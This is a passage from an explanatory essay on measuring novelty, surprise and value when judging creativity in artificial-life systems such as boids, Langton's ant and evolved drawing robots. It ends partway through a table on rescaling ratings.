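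Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024) applied this to boids in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*. They replaced Reynolds's rules with a small neural network, shared by all 128 boids, that steers each boid according to its 16 neighbours. Their program kept a store of 8,192 such networks. In each round it added 32 mutated copies and discarded the 32 least novel networks, scoring each network by its average distance from its two nearest neighbours (the score above, with *k* = 2). After 100,000 rounds, some networks in the store produced ordinary flocking, although the search had not targeted it, and others produced flocks that snaked, grouped or circled.

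They also measured novelty within a run. They compared each sampled frame with the most similar earlier frame, and a run scored well if the two were still not very similar. They scored all 262,144 rule sets that resemble Conway's Game of Life, and the Game of Life came in the top 5 per cent. This is encouraging because people had singled out the Game of Life decades earlier on quite different grounds, but it is a loose check, since the top 5 per cent contains about 13,000 rule sets.

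Using a model at all seems to matter more than which model is used. Judging by eye, Kumar and colleagues found that replacing CLIP with DINOv2, which learned from images alone, produced variety slightly less like what a person would recognise. Comparing raw pixels gave clearly worse results. *Estimating Image Creativity* (2026) independently reports that models relying on patterns in pixel values failed to predict how novel an image seemed to people. People judged novelty partly by how often they would come across something in everyday life, which pixels do not record.

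Kumar and colleagues treat the foundation model as a stand-in for a human observer, so its training data act as a hidden reference set. Someone who has watched flocks for years can tell apart two simulations that would look equally odd to most people, but a model trained mainly on ordinary photographs may not separate them as well. CLIP also works on single frames, which contain little information about how a flock is moving.

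In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025) worked with Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life. CLIP supplied the novelty scores, and a second model, Gemma-3, proposed what the simulation should turn into next. Starting from "a pepperoni pizza", Gemma-3 ignored the pizza and suggested "pulsating bioluminescence". Baid and colleagues suspect that its training data linked images like Lenia's with biology. This bias affected the proposals rather than the novelty scores, but a model that scores novelty could have a similar bias.

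Each score is one minus the similarity to the closest earlier frame, so a similarity of 0.95 gives 0.05. Aiming only at the latest proposal gave an average of 0.052, and aiming at all the proposals so far gave 0.049. Each average has an error of about 0.002, so the difference is weak evidence that the first method produces more novelty within a run. *Expedition & Expansion* (2025) reports a clearer gain on Flow Lenia, a variant of Lenia. Ordinary novelty search often stalls once it has used up nearby novelty, and alternating it with goals that a model describes in words led to more diverse patterns. But the method uses a model's representation of meaning both to set goals and to judge novelty, so it may miss patterns that are hard to put into words.

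*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) recreates Picbreeder with AI models in place of people. On the original website, people evolved images by repeatedly picking the ones they liked and building on one another's results. To measure semantic coverage, the researchers had a model caption every image, converted the captions into lists of numbers, and calculated how widely these spread out. Visual coverage applies the same calculation to the images themselves.

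| Who chose the images | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| A model with default settings | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| The model with 1,000 different personality prompts | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.692 |

The thousand personalities scored slightly higher than people on semantic coverage. However, 10 to 20 per cent of their images were fine-grained, mostly grey patterns that nobody could interpret, and these had by far the highest semantic coverage. Earle and colleagues compare them to adversarial attacks, which are inputs that exploit a model's weaknesses. Random choice also scored almost as well as the model with default settings. Scatter had again produced a misleadingly high score, this time without anyone choosing alignment or spacing.

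Earle and colleagues suggest captioning the same image several times. A recognisable fox should get much the same caption each time, whereas noise might get a different one. A simpler check for flocks is to score a few hundred runs with the steering rules switched off. The observer can then disregard any novelty score that boids can reach without interacting, unless something else sets the run apart.

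## Measuring surprise

Surprise needs its own measure, based on what somebody expected rather than on what has happened before. The scattered flock that scored 0.756 for novelty would not surprise someone who had just switched off the steering rules and so expected scatter. A tight flock would surprise them, even though the records contain many.

### New but expected, familiar but surprising

In *Novelty or Surprise?*, Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) distinguish novelty, which is detected by comparing an observation with memory, from surprise, which comes from a mismatch between an observation and a prediction. A driver who presses the unlock button and then finds the car door locked is surprised, even though a locked car door is familiar.

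Something can also be new without being surprising. In *Searching for Surprise*, Yannakakis and Liapis imagine a game in which players reveal cards one at a time and try to predict the next. If every card so far has been different, the players come to expect another new one. That card is highly novel but not very surprising, and a repeat of the first card would surprise them more.

Barto and colleagues consider an argument that novelty always brings surprise. If an animal is always predicting something, it can't have predicted a thing it has never met, so anything novel must violate a prediction. They leave open whether animals are always predicting. The card game suggests another weakness in the argument, since the players predict "a card we haven't seen yet", and a new card fits that prediction.

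Surprise also depends on whose expectations we use. In a comic piece, the composer Peter Schickele quotes a theme from a Beethoven symphony and then switches to a banal ending. Barto and colleagues cite a study by David Huron, who found that listeners always laugh at the switch. Yet endings like Schickele's are common in Western music, while Beethoven's own continuation has a probability below 0.007. A listener who knew Western music in general but not this symphony would have no reason to laugh.

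### The emergence test

For artificial systems, one option is to use the expectations of somebody who knows the rules. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, took this approach. They were worried that researchers called any unexpected behaviour "emergent" and then stopped looking for its cause. Their test for awarding the label has three conditions:

1. Design: the designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components in a language L1.
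2. Observation: the observer knows the design fully, but describes the global behaviour of the running system in a language L2.
3. Surprise: L1 and L2 are distinct, and the causal link between them is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

A "language" here is more or less a vocabulary. For the boids, L1 includes "neighbour" and "heading", while L2 includes "flock" and "split".

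Ronald and colleagues point out that people are easily surprised, for example by magicians. Their test therefore depends on how hard the observer finds it to get from L1 to L2, because a moment's surprise is not enough. They tried the test on four systems, acting as the observers themselves.

| System | Described in L1 | Described in L2 | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated wasps | Moving about and placing bricks | The architecture of a nest | Emergent |
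| Langton's ant | Single moves, turns and repainted cells | A road that extends indefinitely | Emergent |
| Simulated birds | Separation, alignment and cohesion | A flock that parts around an obstacle and reunites | Emergent in 1987, arguably not any more |
| Mobile robot | Avoiding obstacles and seeking walls | Following a wall | Not emergent |

Each simulated wasp has a lookup table that matches the arrangement of bricks around it to an action. No wasp has a plan of the nest, but the structures they build look strikingly like real nests. Ronald and colleagues marvelled at the results even though they knew the rules.

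The robot is the most informative case because it fails the test. Its designer, Luc Steels, had called its wall-following emergent because the robot neither senses nor uses the category of keeping an equal distance from the wall. Ronald and colleagues replied that anyone who knows the robot is drawn to walls and avoids bumping into things can readily deduce that it will end up travelling alongside walls. Their test is therefore stricter than the usual definition of emergent behaviour. Its third condition, surprise, is the useful one for judging creativity.

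### Langton's ant

Christopher Langton introduced his ant in 1986. It is a single agent on an endless grid of white and black cells, so it is not a multi-agent system. Its entire rule is to turn 90 degrees to the right on a white cell or to the left on a black one, switch the cell's colour and move forward one cell.

Suppose the whole grid starts white. The ant turns right four times, which takes it around a two-by-two block and back to its starting cell, and all four cells are now black. On the fifth step it therefore turns left, paints the cell white and leaves the block. From then on, its path depends on the marks it has already made, and it soon becomes very hard to follow in one's head.

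Etse (2026), in *How Long Can the Escaping Ant Be Confined?*, describes the ant's path as rotationally symmetric for about 500 steps. The ant then wanders with no apparent order until around step 10,000, when it suddenly begins to build a diagonal road, known as the highway, by repeating a cycle of 104 steps.

*Ants on the highway* (Gajardo, Lutfalla and Rao, 2024) explains why the highway never stops once it has started. Every 104 moves, the ant ends up two cells further along each axis of the grid, and the pattern of colours that produced those moves reappears around its new position. If the cells ahead are all white, the ant therefore repeats the same 104 moves forever.

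An observer can work out a few things about the ant without running it. For example, it can't stay within a finite region. The ant turns at every step, so its moves alternate between horizontal and vertical, and it enters any given cell either always horizontally or always vertically. Suppose it did stay within a finite region. Its moves are reversible, so it would have to repeat the same closed cycle forever. Take the rightmost cell in the top row of the cells it visits. If the ant enters this cell horizontally, it must come from the left and then turn either down or up. Because the cell changes colour at each visit, the ant turns down on one visit and up on the next, which takes it out of the region. The same argument works if it enters vertically. This proof rules out one possible future for the ant, but an observer couldn't predict a highway from it.

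The highway also seems to appear when some cells are black at the start. Gajardo and colleagues ran at least 100 million simulations from random 11-by-11 patterns, and the ant reached the highway every time. When Etse wrote in June 2026, nobody had proved that it does so from every finite pattern. Gajardo and colleagues think there might be very rare exceptions. They studied a related ant with four colours, and one of its highways made up only about two in a billion of those it reached.

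### Improbability and Bayesian surprise

The emergence test gives a verdict but doesn't measure the degree of surprise. The simplest way to measure surprise is by improbability. If the observer gave an outcome the probability *p*, its improbability is −log₂ *p* bits, so each halving of the probability adds one bit. Researchers usually call this quantity "surprisal" or "Shannon surprise". *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* describes it as the oldest approach to quantifying how predictable an event is.

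An event can be very improbable without being surprising. Any particular sequence of twenty fair coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 1,048,576, which is 20 bits of improbability. An ordinary jumble of heads and tails is therefore as improbable as twenty heads in a row, but it doesn't surprise anyone.

Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, propose measuring how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs instead. The observer starts with a prior probability P(*M*) for each hypothesis *M*. After seeing the data *D*, the observer uses Bayes' theorem to calculate a posterior probability P(*M*|*D*). Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, which for a list of separate hypotheses is:

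*S* = Σ P(*M*|*D*) × log₂ [P(*M*|*D*) / P(*M*)]

The logarithm is 0 for a hypothesis whose probability stays the same and 1 for one whose probability doubles. The formula averages these logarithms, weighting each by its hypothesis's posterior probability. Itti and Baldi call the unit of surprise a "wow", but since the logarithm is to base 2, we can also measure surprise in bits.

If the observer knows that the coin is fair, there is only one hypothesis, with a probability of 1 before and after the tosses. The Bayesian surprise is therefore zero, whatever comes up.

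Now suppose that the observer thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the coin has two heads. The two measures then give:

| Result of twenty tosses | Improbability | Bayesian surprise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A particular mixture of heads and tails | 20.0 bits | 0.001 bits |
| All heads | 10.0 bits | 9.9 bits |

Twenty heads in a row raise the probability that the coin is two-headed from 0.1 per cent to about 99.9 per cent, while a particular mixed sequence of heads and tails only rules out a possibility the observer hardly believed. Bayesian surprise sensibly ranks the twenty heads as more surprising, whereas improbability ranks the mixed sequence higher. Similarly, each frame of television static is extremely improbable, but viewers soon get bored because they learn nothing from the next one.

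Itti and Baldi also tested their measure on people. They recorded over 10,000 eye movements by eight people watching video clips, and 72 per cent of these went to places with above-average Bayesian surprise. The measure predicted where people looked nearly 20 per cent better than the next best measure, which was based on outliers. This is good evidence that Bayesian surprise is related to where people look. But their program calculated surprise from features such as colour and motion in small patches of the image, so the experiment is much weaker evidence about surprise at how a whole system behaves.

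The ant's highway is a simpler case than the coin. Suppose an observer has read the rule and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the ant will build an endless road from a white grid. The observer then watches the ant repeat its cycle, with only white cells ahead, and becomes certain. The surprise is log₂(1/0.01), or 6.6 bits. It would be 1 bit for an observer who had given the road a 50 per cent chance, and about 0.01 bits for one who had given it 99 per cent. Here the road's improbability, measured in bits, equals the Bayesian surprise, because the hypothesis is that a road will appear. The two measures differ when an improbable event has little bearing on the hypotheses.

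These numbers depend on which formula is used. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, list 18 definitions of surprise and say there is no consensus on which is right. Their version of Bayesian surprise swaps the prior and the posterior, so anyone who becomes completely certain of the road registers infinite surprise, even if they were already 99 per cent sure. Anyone reporting Bayesian surprise should therefore state which version they used.

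According to *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025), improbability conflates how unlikely an event was with how much we learn from it, while Bayesian surprise suffers because beliefs change less as evidence accumulates. To illustrate the second problem, suppose an observer starts by treating every possible frequency of rings in flocks as equally likely. If the first ring comes after 10 runs without one, its improbability is 3.6 bits and the Bayesian surprise is 0.55 bits. We would expect the observer to be far more surprised if the first ring came after 1,000 runs without one. Its improbability would then be 10.0 bits, but the Bayesian surprise would still be only 0.61 bits.

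One remedy is to give the observer another hypothesis, for example that somebody has changed the steering rules. A ring could then change the observer's beliefs much more. Reporting both measures is also worthwhile.

### Does surprise only measure ignorance?

A critic could say that surprise measures the observer's ignorance rather than anything about the ant. The ant does the same thing whether the observer registers 6.6 bits or 0.01 bits, and only the observer's prior knowledge differs. Surprise also fades as people learn, and it would be strange if a behaviour stopped being creative because more people had heard of it, just as *Macbeth* doesn't become less creative for someone who knows it by heart.

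Ronald and colleagues wrote that flocking was a clear case of emergence when Reynolds first reported it in 1987. They conceded that one could argue it no longer passed their test, because the technique had become so common in computer graphics that it had stopped surprising anyone. They concluded that the verdict depends on how sophisticated the observer is.

They may have conceded more than they needed to. People can get used to a behaviour without seeing how the rules produce it. Langton's ant is a year older than the boids and also well known, so if familiarity were enough to remove the label, the ant should have lost it too. If the test is about how hard it is to get from the rules to the behaviour, the ant keeps its label, because knowing that the highway will appear doesn't make it easier to see why.

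Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, describe a kind of surprise that persists after familiarity. They imagine an engineer who evolves a robot to clear litter from office floors. The robot picks up 72 per cent of the litter, but the engineer can't fully explain how in terms of its sensors and motors, and is amazed again with each attempt to work it out. They call this "unsurprising surprise", because the engineer was prepared for it. In *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, they contrast it with "surprising surprise", where people are completely taken aback, as they would be by a new form of life.

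By now the engineer expects the robot to work, so its success causes almost no Bayesian surprise. But the engineer still cannot explain that success, and the Lovelace test relies on the same kind of failure. A failure to explain lasts longer than a failure to predict, but it is still a form of ignorance, and Ronald and Sipper expect it to fade too as engineers understand their methods better.

A stronger reply to the critic is that surprise often requires knowledge. Schickele's joke works on people who know Beethoven's music, and someone who doesn't know how a flock normally behaves has no definite expectation that a ring would violate.

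The source of an observer's uncertainty also matters. Itti and Baldi note that uncertainty can come from randomness, missing information or limited computing power. An observer who knows the ant's rule and the starting grid lacks only computing power, so if the highway is weakly emergent, being surprised by it is not a sign of carelessness. But someone who is surprised by the wall-following robot probably just hasn't thought about it for long enough. A well-informed observer's surprise therefore shows how far the system's behaviour goes beyond what a competent person can work out from the rules.

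Surprise still fades. Once one person has run the ant and described the highway, everyone who hears about it will expect it.

### Recording expectations in advance

Observers can deal with fading by writing down what they expect before the run. Ronald and colleagues suggest this for researchers who think of emergence as a departure from the observer's model, and they propose renaming the first step of their test "Design (Expectations)". If a well-informed observer had written in 1987 that a flock was unlikely to split and reunite, the record would still show today how unlikely that behaviour had seemed. Written forecasts also protect against hindsight, since people easily persuade themselves that they saw something coming.

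An observer might give the ant a 90 per cent chance of wandering forever without a pattern, a 9 per cent chance of staying in a finite region, and a 1 per cent chance of building a highway. If the observer then learned the proof that the ant can't stay in a finite region, the highway's probability would rise to about 1.1 per cent, and its surprise would fall only from 6.6 to 6.5 bits. Understanding the rule better therefore needn't make the highway much less surprising.

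This method is weakest for behaviour that nobody had imagined, which is where surprise matters most, because observers can only list the outcomes they think of. If the road isn't on the list, its prior probability is zero, and under Bayes' theorem no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Adding "something else" to the list helps a little, but it groups a road with a spiral and a programming error. An observer could also exaggerate the surprise by giving everything interesting a very low probability. Checking the observer's past predictions would expose this, because about one in a hundred of the outcomes given a 1 per cent chance should have happened.

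### Naming the observer

Some disagreements about surprise disappear once people say whose surprise they mean. Flocking can have surprised informed viewers in 1987 without surprising a graphics programmer who has used it for years. Specifying the observer is like stating the reference set when judging novelty.

But someone still has to choose whose surprise counts. Suppose ten people read the ant's rule, and their estimates of the chance that it produces a highway range from 0.1 per cent to 20 per cent. Their surprise at the highway would then range from 10.0 bits down to 2.3. All ten know the rule equally well, so it is hard to say whose estimate is right. There is also no natural threshold, in bits, at which a behaviour becomes surprising enough to count as creative.

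### Using a fixed predictive model

A third approach replaces the person with a model that doesn't learn between runs, so the surprise it measures can't fade. This approach builds on work by Mary Lou Maher, Kazjon Grace and others, who treat surprise as the violation of an expectation.

In *Using AI to Evaluate Creative Designs*, Maher and Fisher (2012) tested a simple way to measure surprise on laptops. They compared six Apple laptops, which represented what people were used to, with the Bloom, which students had designed to come apart in two minutes for recycling. A program grouped the laptops into two clusters by their features. The Bloom was 1.8 units from the centre of its cluster, while the others were all within 0.18 of theirs. When allowed three clusters, the program put the Bloom in one by itself. Maher and Fisher count this as surprise because a new cluster changes what people expect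 of later designs.

However, their model was not really fixed in advance. The Bloom stood out largely because of its 14 body parts and its removable keyboard and trackpad. The older laptops were all alike in these respects, and Maher and Fisher admit that probably nobody would have listed such features before the Bloom appeared. The method also measures distance from existing designs without forecasting, so it can't identify something that is new but expected, like the next card in the game.

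Yannakakis and Liapis's algorithm predicts the next generation of an evolving population from two or more earlier ones, and rewards behaviour that differs from the prediction. Suppose the average alignment of an evolving flock was 0.5 in one generation and 0.6 in the next. Simple extrapolation predicts 0.7 for the third. An alignment of 0.7 would then be new but not surprising, while a return to 0.5 would be surprising even though it isn't new, because it is 0.2 below the prediction.

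The result still depends on who chose the model and how. A model that treats each turn of Langton's ant as a fair coin toss gives every turn an improbability of 1 bit, both before the highway and on it, so it doesn't detect the change. A model that looks for exact cycles of up to 200 steps would find the highway, but one that stops at 100 would miss it, because the highway's cycle is 104 steps long. A fixed model also gives the thousandth highway the same score as the first. This keeps the surprise from fading, but only because the model is never updated, and the critic can still ask why surprise should be measured against that model rather than against another model or a person.

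## Judging value and combining the three criteria

A flock that scatters because of a programming error may be new and surprising, but hardly anyone would call it creative. Boden's third criterion, value, would rule it out. Like novelty and surprise, value depends on whose point of view we take. Philosophers also disagree about whether creativity requires value.

### Value to the agents, the designer and the audience

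A behaviour has value to the agents if it helps them survive or earns them reward. It has value to the designer if it serves the purpose of the system, and to an audience if people find it beautiful, interesting or useful. One of the robots from Paul Brown's Drawbots project shows how much these three kinds of value can differ.

Bird and Stokes describe the project's first experiments, which simulated a Khepera, a small wheeled robot common in research, with a pen attached. It had seven sensors: six infrared sensors facing forwards and a line detector underneath that could detect marks in an area of 2 by 2 millimetres. Every sensor was connected to six motor neurons, two each for the left wheel, the right wheel and the pen. At each step, the more active neuron of each pair took control, and the pen's pair determined whether it went up or down. A controller therefore had 42 connection strengths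 and six biases.

The program started with 100 controllers, each encoded as a string of 0s and 1s. In every generation it tested each controller and gave it a fitness score. It then chose strings at random, favouring the fitter ones, and copied them with a 1 per cent chance of flipping each digit. It repeated this for 600 generations, or about 60,000 tests.

The team wanted to influence the drawings as little as possible, so it didn't specify any kind of mark in the fitness rule. A robot gained fitness when its line detector and pen changed state within a short time of each other, for example when it detected a line and soon raised or lowered the pen. Crashing into a wall ended the test and left the robot less time to gain fitness.

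In *Implicit Fitness Functions for Evolving a Drawing Robot*, Bird, Husbands and colleagues report that the fittest robots drew a line around the arena and then added short parallel lines on the second lap. When the fitness rule also rewarded covering the whole arena, robots turned away from the walls at angles and drew in the middle too. Robots of middling fitness followed a wall to a corner and then shuffled back and forth over a mark, moving the pen at the right moments.

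The shuffling was quite valuable to the robot, because it kept earning the robot fitness, and fitter robots had more descendants. An audience would see only a scribble in a corner. The shuffling's value to the designers depends on which of their aims we consider. They wanted to find the simplest mechanism that could count as creative, and a robot that responds to marks without instructions on how to draw is of some interest for that. They also wanted drawings to exhibit, and the scribble was useless for that purpose.

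The phrase "value to the robot" needs caution because, while an animal benefits from food, a simulated robot probably does not benefit from a score its designers defined. The score still determines which behaviours persist, so it is worth recording separately from what people think of the result.

### Does creativity require value?

The usual argument for requiring value is that original nonsense isn't creative. Hills and Bird (2018), in *Creativity Without Value*, reply that this only shows that originality is not sufficient. The other requirement could be something besides value, and they propose imagination, together with having many ideas and the motivation to complete them. (This is the philosopher Alexander Bird, not Jon Bird of the Drawbots project.)

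Another argument is that "creative" is a term of praise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to "progress". We only call a change progress if it is good, and perhaps we only call something new creative if it is good.

The best-known counterexamples are immoral. A torturer who invents a new way of causing pain seems creative, although the invention makes the world worse. David Novitz denied that such cases are creative because he thought creation and destruction exclude each other. In *Explicating ‘creativity’*, Livingston answers that Novitz confuses destroying something with doing harm. A torture device can hurt its victims without destroying them, and someone can create a device for a cruel purpose without contradiction.

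Livingston therefore proposes a weaker condition, effectiveness. A creative action must achieve some end by an original means, whether the end is good, bad or indifferent. The high jumper Valeriy Brumel set six world records with the familiar straddle technique, which was a great achievement but not a creative one. Dick Fosbury was creative because he found a new and effective way to jump, with his back to the bar. Debbie Brill was creative too, since she developed a similar jump independently about two years later. Someone who invents an elaborate chess opening that doesn't help to win games is not creative on this account.

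Gaut's *The Value of Creativity* similarly requires new things to be valuable "of their kind". For example, a torture device can be good as a torture device without being good overall.

Hills and Bird argue against this weaker link as well. They imagine a torturer who devises a new variation on the rack, which turns out to kill its victims too quickly, without enough suffering. It is bad even as a method of torture, but they think the torturer may still have been creative in devising it. They also cite Girolamo Saccheri, who tried several times to prove Euclid's parallel postulate. Historians of mathematics recognise his creativity even though his work was neither successful nor influential. Another of their examples is William Herschel, who discovered Uranus but also thought the Moon was rather like the English countryside. Hills and Bird find it unrealistic to say that Herschel was creative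 only when he was right, because the same powerful imagination produced both ideas.

Livingston's account has a partial answer. Some early aeroplanes took off and then crashed because they couldn't be steered properly, and he says we call them creative failures because part of the design worked. The failed rack might likewise contain an ingenious mechanism that did what its inventor wanted. But this won't help with an invention in which nothing works, and Livingston accepts that such an invention isn't creative.

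The two sides are partly judging different things. Hills and Bird define creativity as a trait of a person, who can have it even when the result is bad. Livingston is mostly concerned with achievements, which need some success. Brainard's *What is Creativity?* starts from the process and treats creativity as a kind of successful exploration, which always has epistemic value (value for knowledge or understanding). Sánchez-Dorado (2020), in *Novel & worthy*, also defends the value requirement against Hills and Bird.

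Hills and Bird's account is hard to apply fully to emergent behaviour. They can drop value because they require imagination, which excludes nonsense, but nobody thinks that a boid imagines anything. If we dropped value without replacing it, the scattered flock would count as creative. Dorin and Korb avoid this by requiring a new framework instead, but anyone who judges single runs by their novelty and surprise needs some kind of value condition.

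Effectiveness is the easiest to test, but testing it requires a specified goal, and Gaut's condition requires specifying what kind of thing is being judged. Hills and Bird point out that an object belongs to many kinds, and that the relevant one is usually the one its creator intended. The robot in the corner intended nothing, and its shuffling was a fairly good way of earning fitness but a poor drawing, so somebody has to decide which kind counts. This brings back the disagreement between agents, designers and audience.

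### Four worries about the drawing robots

Bird and Stokes did not claim that their robots were creative. They required only novelty and a thin kind of autonomy, on which nobody imposes the behaviour from outside, and they accepted that something was missing. They set out four worries, all to do with value:

1. The robots don't evaluate anything. They react to marks, but never prefer one mark to another.
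2. They are short-sighted. A painter can step back to look at the whole picture, while a robot detects only the few square millimetres beneath it.
3. They never finish. A robot stops when it crashes or runs out of time, and not because the drawing is complete.
4. The drawings aren't much to look at. People might find them interesting after learning how they came about, but probably not otherwise.

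Bird and Stokes hoped to deal with all four by giving the robots a fractal detector and rewarding them for drawing fractals. A fractal is a pattern that looks similar at different magnifications. The standard way to measure a fractal's dimension is box counting, which covers an image with a grid and counts the boxes that contain part of the pattern, then repeats this with smaller boxes. Halving the width of the boxes doubles the count for a straight line, which has a dimension of 1, and quadruples it for a filled square, which has a dimension of 2. For a fractal with a dimension of 1.5, the count rises by a factor of about 2.8.

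Bird and Stokes considered three ways of building the fractal detector. The robot's neural network could receive the raw camera image, but evolving a network that recognises fractals from pixels seemed too difficult in the time available. A ready-made program could instead calculate the fractal dimension and pass it to the network, but then a critic could say that the designers had done the evaluating. Bird and Stokes chose a compromise, in which separate units count the boxes at each size and the network has to evolve its own way of comparing the counts.

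They planned to start by rewarding robots for staying near a fractal pattern on one wall, while the other walls had random patterns with the same density of dots. Robots that managed this would go on to distinguish fractals of different dimensions, and finally to draw them.

A robot with a preference for fractals would add marks wherever its surroundings were not yet self-similar. Bird and Stokes count this as a simple form of evaluation. Its short sight would matter less, because the robot could extend the pattern without seeing all of it. It would stop once the pattern covered the floor. People generally like fractals, so the drawings might also be more attractive.

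The answers to the second and third worries are the most convincing. The first worry is harder to answer, because a thermostat also compares its surroundings with a standard and acts on the difference. Bird and Stokes admit that the capacity wouldn't be sophisticated. The designers would also have supplied the standard, because they decided to reward fractals.

As for the fourth worry, being fractal does not make a drawing good. Boden reports Richard Taylor's claims that Jackson Pollock's paintings have specific fractal properties and that people like them best when their fractal dimension is about 1.5. But Katherine Jones-Smith found the same fractal properties in one of her own careless doodles. Boden suggests that people, if asked, might have seen a little merit in the doodle.

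### What the later robots drew

The team's most successful drawings came from a different idea, which did not reward fractals or any other pattern. The program scattered small discs of "food" over part of the arena, and a robot gained fitness the first time its line crossed each disc. The robot had one minute and a fixed amount of energy, which it used only while the pen was down. *The DrawBots*, by Brown, Bigge and colleagues, reports evolving a population of 30 controllers, each with a network of 40 neurons, for 3,000 generations.

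The fittest robots drew sweeping curves that alternated in direction and fanned out like the segments of an orange. According to Bird and colleagues, the gaps between the curves were just wider than a disc of food. This pattern covers an area efficiently because the robots don't waste energy crossing the same disc twice.

The drawings also depended on the robot's body and network. With 20 neurons instead of 40, the robots mostly drew loops. When the motor simulation was more realistic, with inertia and momentum, robots with the larger networks drew circles of various sizes and those with the smaller networks drew spirals.

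Some of the controllers also worked on a real robot. Its curves were closer together than in the simulation, and it tended to begin with a full circle, mainly because its wheels slipped on the shiny whiteboard.

Brown and colleagues found some of these results aesthetically interesting, which was progress on the fourth worry. They had not solved the first, because they were still only planning to use feedback from the drawing itself. The robots drew more attractive pictures without judging them. The pleasing patterns were a by-product of earning fitness, as the earlier scribble in the corner had been.

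The fractal plan seems to have made less progress. Brown and colleagues describe it as under way but give no results, and in 2011 Boden still listed fractals among the features the team was considering.

Brown and colleagues also doubt that people would recognise a creative robot if they saw one. People often fail to recognise creativity in one another. Brown and colleagues' examples include Bach, whom the musical world largely neglected for decades after his death. A low audience rating may therefore reflect the audience as much as the behaviour.

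### Multiplying the criteria

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton multiplies scores for novelty, value and surprise to get a single score for creativity. In *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* (2012), he adapts the rule that an invention must be new, useful and non-obvious to qualify for a patent. He objects to adding the scores because a reinvented wheel would then do well for being useful, and an aeroplane made of cinder blocks would do well for being original. When the scores are multiplied, a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

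In *Scientific Creativity* (2021), Simonton gives the formula as:

*c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

Let *p* be the initial probability of an idea, so 1 − *p* is its originality. Let *u* be its final utility, and *v* how well the person knew that utility before having the idea, so 1 − *v* is the surprise. All these quantities lie between 0 and 1.

Simonton defines all three from the point of view of a scientist working on a problem. A flock has no such point of view, so we have to reinterpret them. We could let *p* be the probability of the behaviour under the system's usual rules, *u* its value to some named party, and *v* how well an observer knew that value in advance. The following figures are invented, and the last column shows the result of averaging the three scores instead of multiplying them.

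| Behaviour | *p* | *u* | *v* | *c* | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A new formation that gets the flock through a narrow gap | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.576 | 0.833 |
| Random scatter | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.567 |
| Familiar flocking | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.367 |

Multiplying the three scores ranks scatter last, as it should, but averaging them ranks it well above familiar flocking, because its originality and surprise make up for its lack of value.

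The formula makes value necessary for creativity, which is disputed. Simonton gives a perpetual motion machine a score of zero, however ingenious it is, because it can't work. Hills and Bird's failed rack would also score zero if it had no use at all, and they would reject that result.

Surprise also has a narrower meaning here than in the measures based on predicting events. Suppose an engineer knows how useful it would be for a flock to pass through the gap, but never expected the boids to do it. Then *v* might still be 0.9, and *c* would fall from 0.576 to 0.072. We could replace 1 − *v* with a measure of how unexpected the behaviour was, but the result would no longer be Simonton's formula. Surprise in bits also has no upper limit, so we would have to decide how to scale it to a range from 0 to 1.

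Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019) rework Simonton's definition and describe a creative outcome as "implausible utility", meaning high utility that people had not expected. Their example is Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift, which scientists did not believe at first.

A single number also doesn't show how a behaviour scored on each criterion. Simonton notes that an idea with scores of 0.5 for novelty, 1 for utility and 0.5 for surprise is as creative as one with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, since both come to 0.25. He sees this as an advantage, because it allows for different styles of creativity. But someone choosing between two flocks with the same overall score would probably want to know which was more useful.

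### Keeping the criteria separate

In *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, Ritchie (2007) judges a program by a whole set of its results and doesn't combine the criteria into one score. People rate each result from 0 to 1 for typicality, which is how clearly it belongs to the intended class, such as poems or jokes, and for quality, which is how good an example of that class it is. Ritchie also considers the inspiring set, the examples that guided the program's construction.

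In this scheme, a result can be novel by being untypical of its class or by not being in the inspiring set; novelty is not rated separately. Ritchie deliberately ignores how the program works, arguing that we usually judge human creativity without knowing what went on in the person's mind.

He builds 18 criteria from these elements. Some test only for basic competence, such as whether the results are typical on average. Others measure what share of the results are good, or how many good results lie outside the inspiring set. The more demanding ones test for results that are good but untypical.

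Suppose that two flocking programs each produce 100 runs, and that viewers judge which runs look like flocking and which are good to watch. These numbers are invented:

| | Program A | Program B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical runs | 90 | 40 |
| Good typical runs | 63 | 20 |
| Good untypical runs | 2 | 12 |
| Share of all runs that are good | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Share of all runs that are good and untypical | 0.02 | 0.12 |
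| Share of untypical runs that are good | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Program A is better at producing good runs, but program B produces six times as many that are both good and unusual. The last row shows that B's unusual runs are no more likely to be good than A's, so B leads only because it produces more unusual runs.

Ritchie meant his criteria as a collection to choose from, though some researchers have treated them as a checklist. They can't all count in favour of creativity at once, because some reward typical results and others reward untypical ones. They are therefore less convenient than Simonton's formula, but they make it easier to see what a verdict depends on. Kim suggests a compromise that keeps the scores separate from the weights used to combine them, so people can change the weights without measuring everything again.

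### How a verdict can be reversed

*Scientific Creativity* describes the 0-to-1 scale as harmless, since simple linear transformations can convert other scales to it. That is true if the conversion only multiplies every score by a constant, because all the products then change by the same factor, but not if the conversion moves the zero.

Suppose viewers rate two flocks from 1 to 5. The first flock gets 5 for novelty, 5 for surprise and 2 for value, and the second gets 4, 4 and 3. We could convert the ratings by dividing by 5, or by subtracting 1 and then dividing by 4:

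| Conversion | First flock | Second flock |
| --- | --- | --- |
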